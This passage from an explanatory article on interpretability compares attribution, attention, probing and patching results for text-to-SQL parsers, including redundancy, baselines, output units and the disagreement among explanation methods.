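| Probe | Found | Found |
| Blocking this cue alone | No effect | No effect |

Blocking both cues lowers the probability from 1 to 0.

All these results are correct, but each would also fit other parsers. Leave-one-out would also give two zeros for a parser that ignored the question and always wrote `year`. Shapley values would also be ½ and ½ for a parser in which each cue added half the probability, though blocking one cue would then cut the probability by half. The interaction score is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the two-cue parser and 0 for the other two, which can be told apart by their Shapley values (0 and 0 for the first, ½ and ½ for the second).

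### Redundancy in the T5 parser

Shao and Nakashole ran an experiment on their T5 parser that closely resembles the toy example. The two "cues" are the two routes by which the question can affect the choice of a column, through the column's own vector or directly through the decoder's attention to the question. They computed the schema's final states with and without the question's words, did the same for the states at the question's positions, and gave the decoder each combination. The table shows its average confidence in the correct column:

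| | Question states include the words | Question states lack the words |
|---|---|---|
| Schema encoded with the question | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Schema encoded without the question | 0.62 | 0.05 |

Leave-one-out gives 0.38 for the schema route and 0.14 for the direct route, a total of 0.52, although removing both routes has an effect of 0.94. The Shapley values are 0.59 for the schema route and 0.35 for the direct route. The interaction between the routes is negative (−0.43), which fits the redundancy seen in the blocking experiments.

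The table also shows why restoring every final state seemed to bring confidence back only to 0.94 instead of 0.99. The published figures for restoring the question (0.57), the schema (0.80) and everything (0.94) are each 0.0489 below the matching entries in this table. They are evidently gains over the starting confidence of 0.05, not confidence levels, so restoring everything does reproduce the normal run.

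Redundancy can also reconcile the attention results with the blocking results. The encoder's attention weights identified relevant columns, yet zeroing the weights from the schema to the question made the model only slightly worse at choosing columns. Zeroing may have left some signs of relevance in place, and the decoder may also be able to find most of the columns without them. Neither explanation shows that the heads with the clearest patterns matter. A researcher could test whether they do by blocking the decoder's direct route and those heads' attention to the question at the same time.

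The small TinySQL model may be redundant too, since two methods chose circuits with different heads that recovered similar accuracy (85.4% and 80.6%).

### Relations that the parser may not use

Suppose the toy parser's hidden state stores a third number, c, that has no effect on f. A probe could recover c perfectly, but changing c would never change the query. The T5 parser may likewise contain information about how columns are related that a probe can recover but that doesn't affect the query.

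The relation probe's overall accuracy of 0.81 hides large differences between relations. The table gives F1 for some of them, using logistic regression. A foreign key is a column whose values refer to rows in another table, and SQL queries often use it to join the two:

| Relation | Parser tuned on Spider | Pretrained T5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two columns linked by a foreign key | 0.90–0.91 | 0.89–0.90 |
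| Two columns in the same table | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Two columns with no special relation | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Question word that exactly matches a column | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The probe finds foreign keys easily. But when Shao and Nakashole zeroed the final states of every schema item except the target column, the decoder's confidence in that column stayed at 0.98. The parser may encode which columns are linked without using this information to choose one, but there are at least three other explanations.

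The probe may be detecting similar column names. The parser's input does not mark foreign keys, but the columns they link often have the same or nearly the same name. This would explain why the pretrained model does almost as well as the tuned one, and why the probe does much worse on columns in the same table, even though the input lists those together.

The encoder may also have used the relations already. Zeroing the final states removes the other columns only after 24 layers, by which time the target column's vector could already contain the relevant information from them.

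Finally, the relations may matter mainly for joins, which the average hides. The experiment left out columns whose names occur more than once in the schema, and these probably include many of the columns used in joins. Table aliases offer some evidence. An alias such as `T1` in `T1.year` shows which table a column comes from, so aliases occur mostly in queries that use several tables. Shao and Nakashole counted how many predictions changed when they corrupted the rest of the schema:

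| Output | Total | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns | 2,002 | 103 | 66 | 1.8% |
| Tables | 1,683 | 123 | 105 | 1.1% |
| Table aliases | 2,039 | 191 | 64 | 6.2% |

The net loss was more than three times as large for aliases as for columns. This is consistent with the parser using information about other schema items when it joins tables, but an alias also depends on the order of the tables, so the loss may not involve foreign keys. The evidence does not firmly show that the parser does not use the relations. A better test would remove only the foreign-key information from the hidden states, for example with LEACE, and measure the parser's confidence in the columns that join two tables.

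### Different baselines

A single method can give different values if the baseline changes. The toy cues each have a Shapley value of ½ when the baseline contains neither cue. If the baseline still contains "1980", both values are 0, because the probability is already 1 before "produced" is added. If the baseline is an average over questions in which each cue independently appears half the time, the starting probability is 0.75, and the remaining 0.25 is split equally, giving each cue 0.125.

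*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements to choices such as the baseline, the meaning of an absent input, the path from the baseline to the input, the kind of perturbation, and the rule for passing scores back through a network. If two methods differ in these choices, a difference between their heat maps reveals little about the parser.

How a researcher fills in missing inputs can change the attributions even for a model that simply adds up its inputs. *GRANITE* (2026) gives an example in which one input contributes exactly twice its value to the output. If the researcher fills in the missing inputs at random, that input gets credit for exactly this contribution. If the researcher chooses values that fit the inputs still present, it also gets credit for a correlated input. Question words and column names are strongly correlated, since people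 tend to ask about things that are in the database. With the second approach, the word "horsepower" could therefore get credit for the column `horsepower`.

### Different units of output

A score also depends on which part of the output it explains and which tokens can receive credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est", which makes an adjective likely. If only the English words can receive credit, "black" receives the most.

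Nguyen used integrated gradients to measure attribution in the language model OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 general-knowledge questions. The model's earlier output received 29% of the attribution, and the question received 25%. Nguyen warns against concluding from such a result that the prompt did not matter. The same caution applies to a high score for `avg` when the parser writes `horsepower`.

Measuring single tokens rather than whole queries can also reverse a conclusion. Setting the encoder's schema-to-question attention to zero barely lowered the T5 parser's confidence in the next column but reduced the number of correct queries by about a fifth.

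### Different questions

Some disagreements remain even when the baseline and the output are the same, because the methods measure different things. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims about models into three levels. Applied to the choice of `year`, they are:

- **Association:** Does the vector for `year` differ between questions that need this column and questions that don't? A probe can test this.
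- **Intervention:** Does changing that vector change how often the parser writes `year`? Zeroing or replacing the vector on many questions can test this.
- **Counterfactual:** For this particular question, would a different vector have led the parser to write another column?

Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. A probe can therefore succeed even when an intervention fails, as with the unused number c. Joshi and colleagues also warn that when an intervention changes a model's behavior, other mechanisms may also produce that behavior.

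People who debug parsers usually ask a counterfactual question, such as what would have made the parser in the study by Rai and colleagues write `horsepower` instead of `hp`. A heat map for `hp` alone does not show this, because the same inputs may have supported `horsepower` almost as strongly. Comparing the scores for both names comes closer to showing it.

### How much the methods disagree in general

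Nobody seems to have measured agreement among attribution, attention and probing on a single text-to-SQL parser. More general studies of agreement between explanation methods mostly concern feature attribution for classifiers.

The term "disagreement problem" comes from Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen methods disagree about the same prediction. Almost all of them compared the top features, their order or their signs instead of the raw scores, since different methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these habits into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the top k features that two methods have in common:

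feature agreement = |top k of method 1 ∩ top k of method 2| / k

Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same rank in both lists. If one method ranks the question word "horsepower" first and the column second, and another reverses them, their feature agreement for k = 2 is 1, but their rank agreement is 0.

"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods to a recurrent network that classified news articles by topic. For the top 11 words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Random rankings would score only about 0.02, because 11 words were a quarter of an average text, so a score below 0.1 can still reflect some agreement. Across all words, LIME's rank correlation with the other methods was between 0.4 and 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's was between 0.2 and 0.4. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a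 rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, so grouping a parser's tokens into whole columns might also improve agreement.

More recent work on language models has found similar disagreement. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, compared SHAP, LIME, word removal, gradient times input, and attention times gradient. They measured the overlap between lists of the top 20 tokens with the Jaccard index:

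J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average overlap score was 0.27, meaning that two lists of equal length shared about 43% of their tokens. Scores ranged from 0.036 to 0.529. SHAP and LIME, which both remove inputs, had one of the highest averages (0.31), while SHAP and attention times gradient had the lowest (0.19). But the comparison used only five texts, one from each medical category, and the scores for SHAP and LIME alone ranged from 0.14 to 0.53. The study also reports more agreement in categories that the model classified well, but one text per category is too few to establish this.

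Similar methods may agree because they share the same weaknesses. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compared 12 methods that trace a model's output to training examples instead of input words. Agreement was high among methods of the same type and lower between types. In the parser study by Rai and colleagues, LERG_S and Kernel SHAP scored almost equally well, but both estimate Shapley values by removing inputs, so their results don't independently confirm each other.

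Attribution methods can also be biased toward certain positions or tokens. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) trained BERT and ModernBERT classifiers on random sequences of 20 tokens with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so the top-scoring token should have been equally likely to appear anywhere. But plain gradients for ModernBERT gave the top score much more often to tokens near the start of the sequence. With integrated gradients, the top-scoring tokens were spread more evenly, but periods ranked first more often than commas. The method that differed most from the others also had the strongest bias.

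The question usually comes before the schema in a parser's input, so a bias toward early tokens would look like a bias toward the question. Reordering the columns would show whether a column's score depends on its position. Swapping the question and the schema would be a stronger test, but only for a parser trained on both orders.

Some explanations disagree because one of them is wrong. Attribution patching, for example, uses gradients to estimate what real patching would find, so the two should agree. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them on two models that control robots. In GR00T N1.7, their rank correlation was 0.97. In π0.5, the estimated effect of changing directions in the instruction was strongly positive, but the measured effect was negative. Close agreement in one model therefore doesn't guarantee agreement in another.

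Which tokens are included also affects these comparisons. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) found that integrated gradients matched the measured effects of removing tokens less well when the comparison included every token. The paper suggests a possible reason, which is that most tokens have scores near zero, where noise dominates. A schema with hundreds of irrelevant columns would cause the same problem, so agreement on the few highest scores is usually more informative than a correlation over the whole input.

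Attention weights have been hard to match to other measures, even for pairs of words. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* found weak and inconsistent correlations between attention weights and Shapley interaction values in a preliminary look at selected sentences. A high weight between "before" and `year` would not show that the parser depends on the two together.

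None of these studies shows which method is right. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, found little agreement among six kinds of explanation and argued against using rank correlation to judge their quality. Two methods can agree because they make the same mistake, and in the two-cue parser they disagree although both are correct. The checks in the following table therefore test the conclusion directly instead of looking for a second method that agrees:

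| Method | Question it answers | Typical false conclusion | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Does the output change if only this input is missing? | An input that scores 0 has no influence | Remove inputs in pairs |
| Plain gradient | Does a tiny change to this input matter? | A confident parser ignores its input | Remove the input completely |
| LIME | Which linear model best fits the output near this input? | The parser itself adds up its inputs | Measure the fit and vary σ |
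| Shapley values | How much does this input add on average? | Inputs with equal scores work independently | Calculate their interaction |
| Integrated gradients | How does the change from the baseline divide among the inputs? | Whatever the baseline already contained did not matter | Use another baseline |
| Attention weights | Which positions does this head read? | The parser chose a column because it had the highest weight | Block that link, alone and together with other routes |
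| Probe | Can a classifier recover this information? | The parser uses the information | Remove it from the hidden states and observe the query |
| Blocking one component | Does the output change without this component? | A component with no effect does nothing | Block possible substitutes at the same time |
| Circuit | Can these components do the task without the others? | The full parser relies only on them | Disable them and leave the rest in place |
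| Logit lens | Which token would the model produce if it stopped at this layer? | The layer has no information about other tokens | Train a probe on the same layer |
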